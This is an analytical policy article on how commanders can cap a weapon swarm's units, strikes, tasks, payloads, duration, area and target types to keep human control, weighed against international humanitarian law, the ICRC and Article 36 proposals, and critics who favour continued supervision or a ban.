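# Operator limits on weapon swarms: capping units, targets, tasks and payloads to keep human control

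## How swarms are directed and what an operator can limit

A weapon swarm is a group of uncrewed drones, vehicles or munitions that coordinate to pursue a common goal. A person gives the group an instruction, and software on board the machines assigns units to search particular streets, relay signals or strike. A few people can therefore direct many weapons without guiding each one by hand. One way to keep a swarm under control is to limit in advance how many units fly, how many targets they may attack, which tasks they may perform and what weapons they carry. These limits are set by the commander, who authorises the use of the swarm, or the operator, who launches and supervises it. Each is an operator limit, or cap, as long as a human sets it and the swarm cannot change it.

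Such limits are one form of human control. Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, uses that term for the extent of human influence on a mission's outcome, including influence through legal review, design, testing and planning as well as at the moment of attack. Diplomats and campaigners more often speak of "meaningful human control", but they have not agreed on what would make control meaningful. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020), in *Swarm Robotics*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, consider the debate too narrow because it focuses on the operator and the final decision to attack, although people at several levels of command make earlier choices that determine much of the result.

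International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs the conduct of war, sets the legal standard. Those who plan an attack must distinguish combatants from civilians, aim only at military objectives, and take feasible precautions to spare civilians. They must not attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military advantage. Caps bear most directly on the ban on means of combat whose effects the user cannot limit, which *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) points to in Article 51 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions.

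States are debating new rules under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) for autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without further human intervention. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so one objector can block a decision. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), opposition from military powers including the United States and Russia kept the November 2026 review conference from opening treaty negotiations. The parties instead gave their Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. Under the group's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft it has been revising, a weapon counts as autonomous even when a human operator has set the parameters of its targets. A swarm under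 strict caps is therefore still an autonomous weapon if its units select and strike targets themselves.

### What makes many drones a swarm

If forty pilots each fly one drone at a supply depot and the defenders shoot one down, the other thirty-nine carry on as before unless a pilot intervenes. In a swarm, software on the remaining units detects the loss and can reassign the missing drone's job to another. Verbruggen treats this internal communication and coordination as the defining feature of a swarm, and would call an attack by many systems without it a "proto-swarm" at most. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli adopt a similar working definition but warn that specialists have not agreed on one.

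Drone light shows are a borderline case of swarming. Intel flew 1,218 drones for its show at the 2018 Winter Olympics, but an external computer commanded them all and the drones did not coordinate with each other. A spectator could not have told whether they were cooperating. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli observe that it is hard to distinguish a swarm from a large group of non-cooperating robots without knowing the algorithms that run them. The number of units does not settle the question either, since some experts accept a swarm of two while others want at least forty.

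The units in a swarm can differ. One drone may carry a camera, another a radio relay and a third a warhead, and some research programmes mix aircraft with ground vehicles. A swarm may carry no weapons, and many autonomous weapons work alone, so Lundgren and Wood treat swarming as a feature that an autonomous weapon may or may not have. Writing in November 2026, they describe swarming technology as not yet fully mature, though developers claim continuing progress.

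An engagement is one use of force by one armed unit against one target. If three drones hit the same truck, that counts as three engagements but one attacked target, so a cap on engagements has a different effect from a cap on targets.

### How the units coordinate

Verbruggen distinguishes four forms of coordination. In one of them, central control, a single leader allocates every task. In a robotic swarm, the leader is a machine that takes the human's command and passes instructions to each of the other units. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli compare this arrangement to air traffic control, where controllers clear each aircraft and pilots fly it. Such a swarm's behaviour is comparatively easy to plan, but losing the leader can cripple it. Designers can reduce that weakness with a rule of succession, such as having the unit with the lowest tail number take over.

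In a hierarchical swarm, commands go to several squad leaders, each directing a handful of units, much as in an infantry platoon. Such a swarm works better than one with a single leader when communications break down, but orders take longer to reach the last unit as the swarm grows.

A swarm that works by consensus has no leader. The units exchange messages and divide up tasks by vote or auction. For example, three drones might each send a bid based on their distance from an unidentified vehicle, and the drone with the lowest bid inspects it.

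In emergent coordination, each unit reacts to the neighbours it senses, as fish do in a school, and a pattern forms across the group. The units don't need to vote, and sometimes they don't need to exchange messages. The group's behaviour is called emergent because it arises from interactions among the units and nobody has programmed it into any one of them. *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015) describes a well-known model of animal groups by Couzin and colleagues. Every individual in the model follows the same rules, moving away from neighbours that are very close, lining up with those a little farther off and approaching those beyond. Three radii set where each of these zones ends. Depending on the radii and starting positions, the group either travels in one direction or turns in a ring. The ring isn't written into any of the rules, which helps explain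 why engineers find emergent behaviour hard to predict.

Many roboticists reserve the word "swarm" for the two leaderless forms, but policy discussions usually use it for all four. Real designs are likely to mix the forms. For example, a swarm may use consensus to share data and follow a leader along its route. The mix matters for capping the group's total strikes, because such a cap needs a running count. A central leader can keep that count, but in a purely emergent swarm no unit observes the whole group, so there is no obvious place to keep it.

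### How people steer a swarm

Once a swarm is too large for anyone to fly its units one by one, the human has to direct the group as a whole. Kolling and colleagues sort the ways of doing this into four categories, and Verbruggen applies the same categories to military swarms.

The simplest way to direct a swarm is to switch its behaviours. Designers load a library of behaviours onto the units, and the operator picks one, such as "search", and later another, such as "return". The US Naval Postgraduate School has worked on such menus, which it calls playbooks, and Verbruggen expects them to become the most common method on the battlefield. Each switch takes only one short command, so the method puts little load on the radio link. But the operator can choose only from the behaviours the designers wrote.

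Changing a parameter alters a number within a behaviour but keeps the behaviour itself. If the operator raises the minimum distance between units, for example, a search line spreads out and covers a wider strip of ground. The effect depends on how the units then react to one another and to their surroundings. Because the outcome is hard to foresee, engineers fix most parameters during design rather than leaving them to operators.

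An operator can also guide selected units and let the rest respond. In one experiment that Kolling and colleagues describe, a person drove a single robot in a swarm searching for radiation sources, and that robot's movements pushed or redirected its neighbours. Swarms with a human operator were significantly better at finding the sources than a fully autonomous swarm. Driving a unit requires a near-continuous link with very little delay, which may not be available on a battlefield.

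The last method is to alter the environment, usually a virtual copy of it. The operator places a beacon on a digital map, and every unit that comes near it changes course or starts a particular behaviour. Virtual "pheromones" work in a similar way and can fade over time like a scent trail. In simulation, operators have used them to direct up to 50,000 robots. This method is not necessarily easy to use, however. In a foraging test, untrained people did better by switching behaviours than by placing beacons.

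All of these methods direct a swarm towards something the operator wants, whereas a limit takes options away, sometimes with the same machinery. If the library of permitted behaviours contains no strike behaviour, no later command can trigger one. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli count bounds of time and space as a separate way of controlling a swarm, and describe how the US Air Force came to use such bounds when it began testing Perdix, a swarm of 103 small drones released from a military aircraft. Planners asked for a flight plan for each drone, but there were none because the drones work out their paths in the air. The planners had to get used to asking instead for a "box", a space inside which any path was acceptable.

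### What each limit counts and who sets it

A cap on units limits how many drones, vehicles or munitions the crew releases. It is the easiest limit to check, because people can count the units on the ground, but it needs careful wording. A cap of forty launched is stricter than a cap of forty in the air at once, which lets the crew replace every loss and so launch more than forty over a day.

A cap on targets attacked can count engagements or distinct targets. A cap of ten engagements stops the swarm after ten uses of force, whatever they hit. A cap of ten distinct targets stops it from attacking an eleventh but does not limit how many units strike each of the ten.

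Limits on task types list what the units may do, such as search, relay signals, jam a radar or strike. In a mixed swarm the list may differ between units, so that thirty may only search while ten may also attack. How tightly these limits constrain a swarm depends on how finely the designers have divided the tasks. Some research programmes aim at commands as broad as "secure perimeter", and Ekelhof and Persi Paoli note that the robots would have to work out among themselves what securing a perimeter involves. A commander who permits such a broad task may unintentionally permit the use of force.

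A payload cap limits the weapons or other equipment each unit carries, including the number and type of munitions and the amount of explosive in them. This is a per-unit limit, so each unit can keep to it without hearing from the others. A total of ten engagements shared among forty units is a collective limit, which holds only if information about each strike reaches the other units.

An operator can also limit duration, area and target type. A duration limit restricts the time from launch, or from the moment when the units may first use force. An area limit restricts where the units may fly or, more narrowly, where they may strike. A limit on target type confines them to certain target profiles, which are the sensor patterns that a weapon treats as targets, such as the emissions of a particular air-defence radar. The International Committee of the Red Cross, ICRC (2026), recommends binding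 law that would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and confine the others to military objectives "by nature", a category that includes a tank but not a civilian building that troops have occupied.

The seven limits have different origins. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the GGE on LAWS lists target types, duration, area and the number of engagements in its 2025 draft, and had already mentioned target types, duration and scope in its 2023 report. Verbruggen lists modes of operation, area and time among the things military planners can restrict once a weapon is in service. Neither the GGE nor Verbruggen lists caps on units and payloads, which come from ordinary decisions about what to load and launch.

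The stage at which people set a limit determines whose judgement goes into it. Verbruggen illustrates this with two missile-defence systems, neither of them a swarm. For each new mission of the naval system Aegis, commanders write a doctrine that limits how the system may act in specific situations. Operators of the land-based Patriot choose from several modes that engineers programmed beforehand. On one reading, Aegis reflects the intent of the mission commander, while Patriot reflects that of the designers and testers. No standard division of labour exists for swarms, but how each limit works suggests the following one.

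| Limit | Design | Mission planning | Launch | Flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | Launcher and software set a ceiling | Commander picks the number | Crew releases that number | Operator can recall units; adding any takes another launch |
| Targets attacked | Engineers build the counter and the stop | Commander picks the number | Operator loads it | Operator can change it over a working link |
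| Task types | Engineers write the library of behaviours | Commander permits part of it | Operator loads the permissions | Operator switches among permitted tasks |
| Payloads | Airframe sets what a unit can carry | Commander picks munitions and load | Crew fixes the load before release | Nobody can add to it |
| Duration | Battery or fuel sets a ceiling | Commander picks the time window | Clock starts | Operator can end the mission early over a working link |
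| Area | Navigation equipment sets the precision | Planners draw the box | Operator loads it | Operator can move the box over a working link |
| Target type | Engineers build and test the profiles | Commander selects among them | Operator loads the selection | Operator can withdraw a profile over a working link |

The payload cap is the most reliable limit, because no software error or false message can add explosive to a drone after takeoff. The cap on targets attacked is the most vulnerable, because it depends on the counter that engineers built, the number that somebody loaded and what the units report during the mission.

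### How the limits combine

A simple bound on the whole follows from the definitions, without any help from law or doctrine. Let N be the number of units launched, m the number of munitions on each, and K the cap on engagements. Count every munition that a unit releases as one engagement, and suppose that no unit lands to reload. The swarm runs out of permission after K engagements and out of munitions after N × m, so whichever number is smaller comes first:

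engagements ≤ min(N × m, K)

If every munition holds the same charge of c kilograms, the explosive that the swarm uses in those engagements has a ceiling too:

explosive used ≤ c × min(N × m, K)

If an operator launches forty one-way drones, which destroy themselves when they strike, and each carries an illustrative 2 kg charge, N × m is 40. With no cap on engagements, the swarm can make at most forty strikes and use 80 kg of explosive, because the number of drones launched is itself a physical cap. Setting K at 10 lowers the maximum to ten strikes and 20 kg. Setting K at 50 has no effect because the swarm can't make that many strikes.

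The commander could also limit the swarm to ten strikes by launching only ten drones, which doesn't depend on a working counter. But the swarm would then have no spares. With forty drones and a cap of ten strikes, it can lose thirty drones and still make all ten strikes. With only ten drones, each loss means one fewer strike.

If the forty one-way drones are replaced with forty reusable drones that carry four munitions each, with the same 2 kg charge, N × m rises to 160 and the explosive on board to 320 kg. The number of units is then a poor guide to the force available. A cap of ten engagements still limits the swarm to ten strikes and 20 kg, but a failure in the software that enforces the cap would have much greater consequences. If the counter fails, the maximum number of strikes rises from K, which is ten, to N × m, which is forty for the one-way drones and 160 for the reusable ones.

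A payload cap narrows that gap. If each of the forty reusable drones carries one munition instead of four, the fallback drops from 160 to forty. If the crew arms only ten drones, with one munition each, and sends the other thirty up unarmed to search and relay, the fallback is ten, the same as the software cap.

A cap has to state the period it covers as well as the number, because reusable drones can reload. If the forty reusable drones land, take on four more munitions each and fly again, they could carry at most 320 munitions over the two flights, and a cap of ten per flight would allow twenty.

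When payloads are unequal, a cap of K engagements limits the total explosive delivered to the sum of the K largest charges in the swarm. If ten of the forty one-way drones carry 5 kg each and the other thirty carry 1 kg each, a cap of ten engagements allows up to 50 kg, because the ten drones that strike may be the ten that carry 5 kg. Multiplying the cap by the average payload, which is still 2 kg, would give only 20 kg.

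A cap on distinct targets alone gives weaker protection than a cap on engagements. With ten targets allowed and no cap on engagements, all forty one-way drones could strike, four to a target, and use the full 80 kg. A cap of ten engagements also limits the swarm to ten targets, because each engagement has one target.

The formula covers only the explosive used in engagements, but some of the remaining explosive may also detonate. After a swarm of forty one-way drones has made its ten permitted strikes, up to thirty drones are still flying, carrying up to 60 kg of explosive in total, and they must eventually come down. The GGE on LAWS lists timely deactivation, self-destruction and self-neutralisation among its measures for autonomous weapons. Self-destruction detonates a charge that an engagement counter would not record.

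Limits on duration, area and target type do not change the maximum number of engagements, but they restrict when, where and against what the swarm can use them. Permission for ten engagements within one hour, inside one depot and against armoured vehicles only is far narrower than permission for ten engagements anywhere that day. Even so, the commander cannot tell from the plan how many possible targets there will be. If six vehicles match the target profile at launch, a seventh may arrive before the hour ends, and a civilian vehicle that produces the same sensor pattern will also match.

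## The case for limits set before launch

The argument for limits starts from IHL, which gives people the duty to judge an attack. They can't do that unless they can foresee its effects, and limits on number, target type, time and place narrow those effects. If the limits leave few enough possible outcomes for a commander to judge all of them before launch, then on this argument the swarm stays under human control, even though the commander doesn't know which vehicle it will strike or when, and nobody approves each strike.

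Requiring a person to approve every strike can give worse control than setting limits before launch. Article 36, a British campaign group, coined the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks", which its managing partner, Richard Moyes, explained in a 2016 background paper. On that account, a person who presses a fire button because a computer prompts it, without understanding the situation, has no substantive control. Devitt (2023) adds in *Meaningful Human Command* that training can speed up rule-of-thumb decisions to a point, but not reflective ones. A commander who spends a day studying a depot with a legal adviser may well judge better than an operator who has a few seconds for each of ten prompts.

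### How limits make an attack possible to judge

Additional Protocol I addresses its rules on precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) concludes that humans must determine whether an attack is lawful, whatever technical tasks machines perform. The organisation Article 36 takes the same view. A weapon that fires at heat patterns typical of armoured vehicles runs a process whose results a commander has anticipated, and does not itself apply the law. This division of roles supports the case for limits because the software does not need to weigh civilian lives against military advantage.

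Experts disagree about whether software could ever do that weighing. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, describes two camps at an expert workshop. One held that better technology might some day overcome the legal difficulties, and the other that the law requires human judgement however good the technology gets. Both agreed that users must at least control the weapon's parameters of use, its surroundings and the way people interact with it, so the case for limits does not depend on settling the dispute.

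The law requires users to be able to limit a weapon's effects, so they must be able to predict them. Boulanin and colleagues set the standard at "reasonable certainty" about the effects rather than full certainty. Article 36 accepts that users of existing weapons already have some doubt. An artillery crew, for example, does not know exactly who will be near the target when the shell lands.

The user of an autonomous weapon faces more uncertainty, since they don't choose the particular target. The ICRC therefore expects the user to make sure, when activating the weapon, that any strike it could make would be lawful, and to allow for reasonably foreseeable changes between activation and a strike. This applies across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. In the ICRC's view, nobody can do this without strict constraints on the weapon and its surroundings. On that reading, a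 commander who sets no limits can't make the required judgement.

Limits on time and area work by reducing what can change. Article 36 argues that for environments of equal complexity, a larger area and a longer operation always mean less control, because people and objects come and go and the commander's own intentions may shift. A simple model gives a sense of scale. Suppose that civilian vehicles matching the target profile appear at a rate of λ per square kilometre per hour, and that the swarm is active over A square kilometres for T hours. Then:

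expected civilian matches = λ × A × T

At an illustrative rate of 0.5 such vehicles per square kilometre per hour, a swarm active over four square kilometres for six hours would encounter twelve on average. A swarm active over one square kilometre for one hour would encounter an average of one every two missions. The rate depends heavily on the place, and Article 36 notes that a commander may understand a large stretch of sea better than a smaller piece of land.

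The rate also depends on the target profile. The ICRC compares a weapon triggered by the signature of a type of military submarine with one meant for utility trucks that soldiers have taken over. A merchant ship is unlikely to set off the first, but fleeing civilians may be driving the same kind of truck as the soldiers. A target's legal status can also change. A bus that carried troops in the morning may be a civilian object again by the time a drone reaches it, whereas a tank usually remains a military objective throughout the mission.

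Capping the number of strikes reduces the risk of error. In its formal position on autonomous weapons, ICRC (2021) lists a higher number of strikes among the factors that make the user's original judgement more likely to become out of date. Suppose each strike has a 2% chance of hitting something the law protects. The expected number of errors is 0.2 over ten strikes and 0.8 over forty. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is about 18% for ten strikes and 55% for forty.

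The units in a swarm can share the same faulty target profile, so their errors may well not be independent. In the worst case every strike is wrong, and the cap determines whether there are ten wrong strikes or forty. Limits on time, place and target type make a mistaken judgement less likely, and a cap on strikes limits the damage if one is made anyway, which is a good reason to use them together.

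Armed forces already limit how they use their autonomous weapons. According to the ICRC, they generally aim these weapons at military objects such as projectiles, radars and ships, mostly run them in autonomous mode for short periods, and keep them away from civilians. This shows that limits are practical. It is weaker evidence that limits are enough by themselves, because human operators also watch almost all of these weapons in real time and can intervene.

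### Who proposes which limits

The main proposals overlap a good deal, but each pairs its limits with other requirements.

| Proposal | Limits on use | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Boulanin and colleagues, 2020 | Target type, task, time, area, weapon effects | Deactivation and fail-safe mechanisms; control of the surroundings, for example by keeping civilians out; supervision |
| ICRC, 2021 position | Target type, duration, area, scale of use, situations of use | Effective supervision, with timely intervention and deactivation; bans on unpredictable weapons and on those that target people |
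| Article 36, comments of 2025 | Target type, duration, area, scale of the operation | Users who understand the system and its effects; no changes to the system without meaningful control |

The ICRC wants these limits in binding law. Its 2021 position counts the number of strikes as part of "scale", and in its 2025 paper it asks for limits on the number of strikes in a single operation. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC urges states to keep the draft ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as international humanitarian law requires. It also urges them to restore the rule restricting targets to military objectives by nature, which was in earlier versions of the rolling text.

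Article 36's *Key comments on the current CCW GGE 'rolling text' on autonomous weapons*, written for the expert group's session in March 2025, welcomes the draft's limits but points out that the draft did not clearly require users to understand the system and what it might do in the place where they use it. Without that understanding, a user can set limits but exercises very little judgment, as when someone types "ten engagements, one hour" into a console without knowing what the sensors mistake for a tank.

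None of the three lists includes a cap on the number of units, although number is what alarms many people about swarms. Article 36's *Swarms* (2019) reports fears that "essentially unlimited numbers" of armed mini-drones could become scalable weapons of mass destruction. The lists don't name payload either, but the limit on weapon effects in the SIPRI and ICRC study comes close. That study is also the only one of the three to list tasks. The case for capping units and payloads therefore has to rest on the reasoning about foreseeable effects, which applies easily because both caps limit the force that a failed counter could release.

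### One attack or many

Most IHL rules on targeting apply to an "attack", which Article 49 of Additional Protocol I defines as acts of violence against the adversary, in offence or defence. If a commander sends forty drones to a depot with permission for ten strikes, that definition does not settle whether this is one attack or ten, or whether an attack begins at launch or when a drone picks out a truck.

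Boulanin and colleagues hold that an attack begins when the weapon is activated, because from then on anything in the area that fits the target profile is in direct danger. They draw on a 1982 survey about mines, in which military lawyers generally felt that an attack exists whenever a laid mine directly endangers someone. On another view, an attack begins only when the weapon detects or selects a target. The duty to verify the target would then arise in mid-flight, when no person is involved, and could hardly be met unless someone approved each strike.

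The ICRC agrees that an attack begins at activation, but it counts a separate attack each time the weapon selects and engages a particular person or object. Three drones that hit one truck together make three engagements but a single attack. Ten strikes on ten trucks make ten attacks, and the commander must judge all of them before activation.

Whether a launch counts as one attack or several affects the proportionality test, which compares expected civilian harm with military advantage. Suppose a swarm is sent against ten trucks, and nine will be in an empty field and the tenth beside an occupied apartment block. If the launch is one attack, the commander weighs the danger to the residents against the advantage of destroying all ten trucks, and may find it acceptable. If each strike is a separate attack, the commander weighs the same danger against the advantage of destroying one truck,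 and that strike may be unlawful. A commander who can't tell where the trucks will be has to assume that any of them could end up beside the block. The sensible response is to exclude the block from the permitted area.

Australia, Britain, France, Germany and several other states hold that military advantage should be assessed for the attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this where the strikes are connected, as when loitering munitions hit several radars to bring down one air-defence system. The commander still has to assess each strike, but may value each radar for its part in the larger result. The attack as a whole must also be a finite event with defined limits. Caps on time, area and number of strikes can set those limits, but they don't connect the strikes to each other, so ten unrelated trucks are still separate objectives even if one operator released all the drones.

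Additional Protocol I also restricts when commanders can treat several targets as one. Under Article 51(5)(a), a bombardment is indiscriminate if it does this with clearly separate military objectives in a town or similar concentration of civilians. Pollard, in *Regulating armed swarms*, argues that a swarm can count as a bombardment. Pollard assesses deployments at the moment a decision-maker authorises them, and concludes that a significant number of autonomous swarm deployments would breach the rule on proportionality.

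Article 36 worries that autonomy will lead people to define "attack" so broadly that a single human judgement covers a whole campaign. It accepts that one attack may include several strikes on several objects, but insists that each attack have limits in space, time or concept. It also holds that a machine must not go from one attack to the next without a new human judgement. If each target counts as a separate attack, as it does for the ICRC, that rule would stop a swarm after its first target, unless one decision before launch can serve as the human judgement for every attack.

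Whether a decision made before launch can keep a strike under human control depends on how specific the decision is. The advocacy group Article 36 wants it to concern a particular military objective in the circumstances at the time. Permission to strike "the fuel trucks in this depot during the next hour" plausibly meets that standard, but "any military vehicle in the province this week" is too broad in time and place, even with a cap of ten strikes.

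For precautions, when the attack starts matters as much as the count. If every attack begins at launch, the commander must verify the targets and choose the means before launch, using information that is still fresh. But the duty to cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful continues after launch, and the ICRC states that advance instructions will not be sufficient precautions on their own. Limits therefore reduce the need to intervene but don't remove it. Article 36 ties the need for a way to intervene to how long the system operates, which suggests that commanders should shorten a swarm's operating time if they are less confident of reaching it through jammed radio links.

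### Writing the judgement down

Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes recording such a decision in an advance control directive. It is modelled on the advance care directive in medicine, in which patients state which treatments they want or refuse in case they later become unable to decide. In both, someone makes a choice that others carry out later, and that choice can have grave consequences. Under Devitt's proposal, the commander who authorises the directive is accountable for what the machines do under it.

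Most of the work happens before anyone signs. The commander plans with lawyers, engineers and operational experts, and runs the system through simulations. Devitt suggests testing a swarm at high speed against many risks, then showing people the varied results so they can develop guidance for its use. In simulation, staff would slow down a fast system to examine each decision, and speed up a slow one so that everyone keeps paying attention.

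Devitt lists nine examples of what the directive could contain. They include a description of the system, the terrain and weather it can handle, the permitted missions and their parameters, the commander's goals and tolerance for risk, and who is responsible for which function. Others cover safety procedures, the recovery of damaged machines and records for later review. Devitt does not set the operational limits themselves. The people who write each directive would have to do that, and the format would allow them to cap strikes at ten or set no cap at all.

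Devitt acknowledges that advance care directives have a discouraging record in medicine. They have helped some patients, but much evidence indicates that they fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because real illnesses develop in ways that nobody discussed. Devitt replies that a machine, unlike a patient, can't change its mind about the agreement, and that planners can restrict it to the functions they can foresee. This reply is an argument for tight limits, because the fewer things a swarm may do, the fewer situations its directive has to cover.

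The analogy is also weak because a patient accepts risks to their own body, while a commander accepts them mostly for other people, including civilians who have no say in the directive. Devitt answers that commanders face legal responsibility and moral injury, which may give them reason to take care but does not amount to consent. A directive is better understood as evidence of who decided what, and on what information. That evidence could be useful, since Devitt holds that a commander who received only part of the relevant facts can't bear full moral responsibility for the result.

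### A number in treaty law: cluster munitions

The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions is a precedent for writing a maximum number into a weapons treaty. It bans munitions that release explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kg each. Article 2(2)(c) exempts a munition that meets five conditions, which it sets to avoid indiscriminate area effects and the risks from unexploded submunitions. The munition must contain fewer than ten explosive submunitions, and each of these must weigh more than 4 kg, be designed to detect and engage a single target object, and have both an electronic self-destruction mechanism and an electronic self-deactivating feature.

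The reasoning closely resembles the argument from foreseeable effects. A munition with at most nine submunitions, each limited to one target, can make no more than nine strikes. The drafters also required two safeguards against leftover explosives and a sensor that seeks out one object, and a munition that fails any one condition loses the exemption. Some sensor-fused munitions meet all the conditions, and the ICRC counts sensor-fused munitions among the autonomous weapons already in use.

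The precedent only partly applies to swarms. The treaty limits submunitions per munition but doesn't cap how many munitions an army fires, so twenty exempt shells could release 180 submunitions in one attack. A useful rule for swarms would have to count strikes per operation. Compliance would also be harder to check, because an inspector can confirm the number of submunitions in a shell from its design, whereas a commander chooses the size of a swarm at the time of use.

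Unlike a payload cap, the weight condition sets a minimum of four kilograms, which discourages designers from packing a shell with many small bomblets. A maximum charge per drone would make each strike weaker but might encourage larger numbers of light drones, unless the number of units were also capped. The convention also doesn't bind the United States, Russia or China, which have not joined. For states that have joined, it may already cover some swarms. On a plain reading of the definition, a missile that releases a dozen armed one-way drones of three kilograms each could be a cluster munition, regardless of the software linking the drones.

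### Limits for each mission: Aegis and Patriot

The rules that Aegis commanders write for each mission, called doctrine, are a precedent for limits set before launch. A person must also insert a physical key before Aegis can fire a missile. Verbruggen, drawing on Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, finds that Patriot's preset modes leave operators much less room to adapt the system to the mission. The contrast supports the claim that people can exercise control by writing rules in advance.

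Both systems work under conditions that an attacking swarm would lack. They defend against aircraft and missiles, which are far easier than trucks to tell from civilian objects. An Aegis crew is on the same ship as the launchers and can watch the system and stop it. A swarm sent against ground targets flies away from its operator, may lose contact, and spreads out among objects that may be civilian. Its commander would need narrower limits than an Aegis commander does, but could rely on them less, because a collective cap on strikes depends on the units keeping a shared count.

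The procedure transfers to swarms better than the safety record does. If the software allows it, staff could write a doctrine for each swarm mission, test it in simulation and require a physical act by a named person to arm the units. A swarm whose operator picks from a fixed library of behaviours is closer to Patriot. A commander would have Aegis-style control only if the designers had let the commander set the number of strikes, the area, the time window and the target types.

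## The case for continued human control or a ban

Critics of operator limits reject the assumption behind them, that a commander can finish judging an attack before it begins. They argue that a swarm still has too many choices to make after launch, and that even under the tightest cap, a machine selects the people it kills. They add that a cap does not restrain an operator who wants a massacre. Some conclude that people must stay in control throughout the operation, others that states should ban some or all of these weapons, and many campaigners want both.

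### What stays open after launch

Verbruggen argues that a swarm is a platform, or a system of platforms, rather than a munition. A platform, such as an aircraft or a ship, carries weapons and can use them in many ways. A swarm in flight has far more possible actions than an artillery shell, which can't wait an hour, change targets or come back once fired. The swarm's units also react to one another. Verbruggen concludes that people need some control after launch, and that standards written for munitions don't fit swarms.

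Before an ordinary air strike, legal advisers review the plan, and the pilot or drone operator checks just before firing whether the situation has changed. A swarm's operator may be unable to make that last check, because the radio link is slow and cheap units carry simple sensors. Limits set before launch still allow for legal review, but they can't replace the last check. A cap of ten strikes on a depot within six hours, for instance, doesn't stop the units from striking just as civilian drivers arrive. If the swarm also works out its own plan, Verbruggen adds, nobody can guarantee that the plan complies with the law.

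Older autonomous weapons mostly avoided this problem. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), a report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, gives several reasons, including that the user was beside the weapon and could adapt it or switch it off, and that the target profile was simple, such as a projectile in the sky. A swarm sent over the horizon has no user beside it, and a swarm sent against vehicles in a town lacks a simple target profile.

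A drone attack can comply with limits on units and strikes and still kill civilians. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, and it flew without any link to its operators. It failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. The drone flew alone, carried one charge and had a defined type of target, so it would have satisfied almost any cap on units or strikes. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim", and that once jamming cuts the link, only what they entered before launch matters for liability.

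The case is stronger evidence against relying on caps than it is for live control. The drone apparently killed those people because it flew badly, and human-piloted drones crash too. A narrower area limit might have helped, but only if the operators had known where people were sheltering.

Supporters of limits can reply that the difference between a platform and a munition is one of degree. One-way drones with permission to strike armoured vehicles in one depot for ten minutes have few actions available and are close to being munitions. Live control is also less dependable than it sounds. Verbruggen reports that a swarm needs time to settle after each command, and that repeated orders to regroup can scatter a partly fragmented swarm further. Commanders could instead decide before launch what the units do when the link fails, such as abandoning the attack and returning.

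That default keeps people in control but lets the enemy stop the mission easily by jamming the link, and resistance to jamming is one of the main reasons armed forces want autonomy. *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming* (Hälterlein, 2025) describes military planners as trying to avoid governing a swarm either too much or too little, because tight control removes the adaptability they want. The case for continued control is therefore strongest for long missions over wide areas, which are also the missions where an operator is most likely to lose the link. The Red Cross already asks for supervision as well as limits, so Verbruggen's argument is mainly an argument against relying on limits alone.

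### Two levels of autonomy

Verbruggen draws on earlier work by M. L. Cummings to distinguish two relationships in a swarm. The first, between the human and the swarm, concerns how much the commander decides and how much the swarm decides for itself. The second, between each unit and the swarm, concerns how freely the unit carries out its part of the swarm's task. Even when people choose every target, the units may have some freedom in how they attack it.

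A commander who names ten fuel trucks and forbids strikes on anything else has tight control over a swarm's targets. The drones still assign the trucks among themselves and set the direction and timing of each strike. If some carry 5 kg of explosive and others 1 kg, a drone with 5 kg may strike the truck beside an apartment block. The strike would comply with the cap and the target list, but the danger to the residents would depend on an allocation that no person made.

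Limits on individual units don't limit what the swarm does as a whole. If each of forty drones may strike only once, and only within its own street, the swarm can still make forty strikes without any drone breaking its limits. The drones could also converge on one end of a depot, where their combined blasts might bring down a building that no single charge would damage. For reasons like these, Verbruggen doubts that a single "level of autonomy" rating can describe a swarm.

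The natural answer is to limit both the group and each unit. A cap on engagements applies to the group, while a payload cap and a no-strike zone apply to every unit, whatever the group decides. In the example, a 1 kg maximum payload would have ruled out the worst allocation. These limits still leave the timing and order of the strikes to the swarm, and planners can restrict those only by giving up more of its flexibility.

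One drone's error can also spread through the swarm. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021), Kallenborn, an analyst of drone swarms and weapons of mass destruction, says that if one drone passes a mistake to 10,000 others, they all make it. An essay from the Council on Foreign Relations argues instead that sharing information within a swarm gives armed forces another way to verify military targets. Sharing could have either effect, depending largely on whether the other drones check a report with their own sensors or simply accept it.

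### When a machine selects people

Suppose a commander permits ten engagements against enemy fighters in a district, and thirty people there match the target profile. The swarm kills ten of them. The cap may have saved twenty lives, but no person decided that these ten should die and the others live. Anyone who believes only a human may decide to kill a human will find even a cap of one unacceptable.

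A soldier can hold fire even when someone fits the description of a lawful target. In *Targeting people*, a 2019 policy note for Article 36, Maya Brehm argues that attackers have a duty to keep exercising that discretion. Software that commits to a strike in advance removes that discretion. Brehm also holds that someone must be able to explain and justify each death, and that a match between sensor data and a profile is not a moral reason for killing someone.

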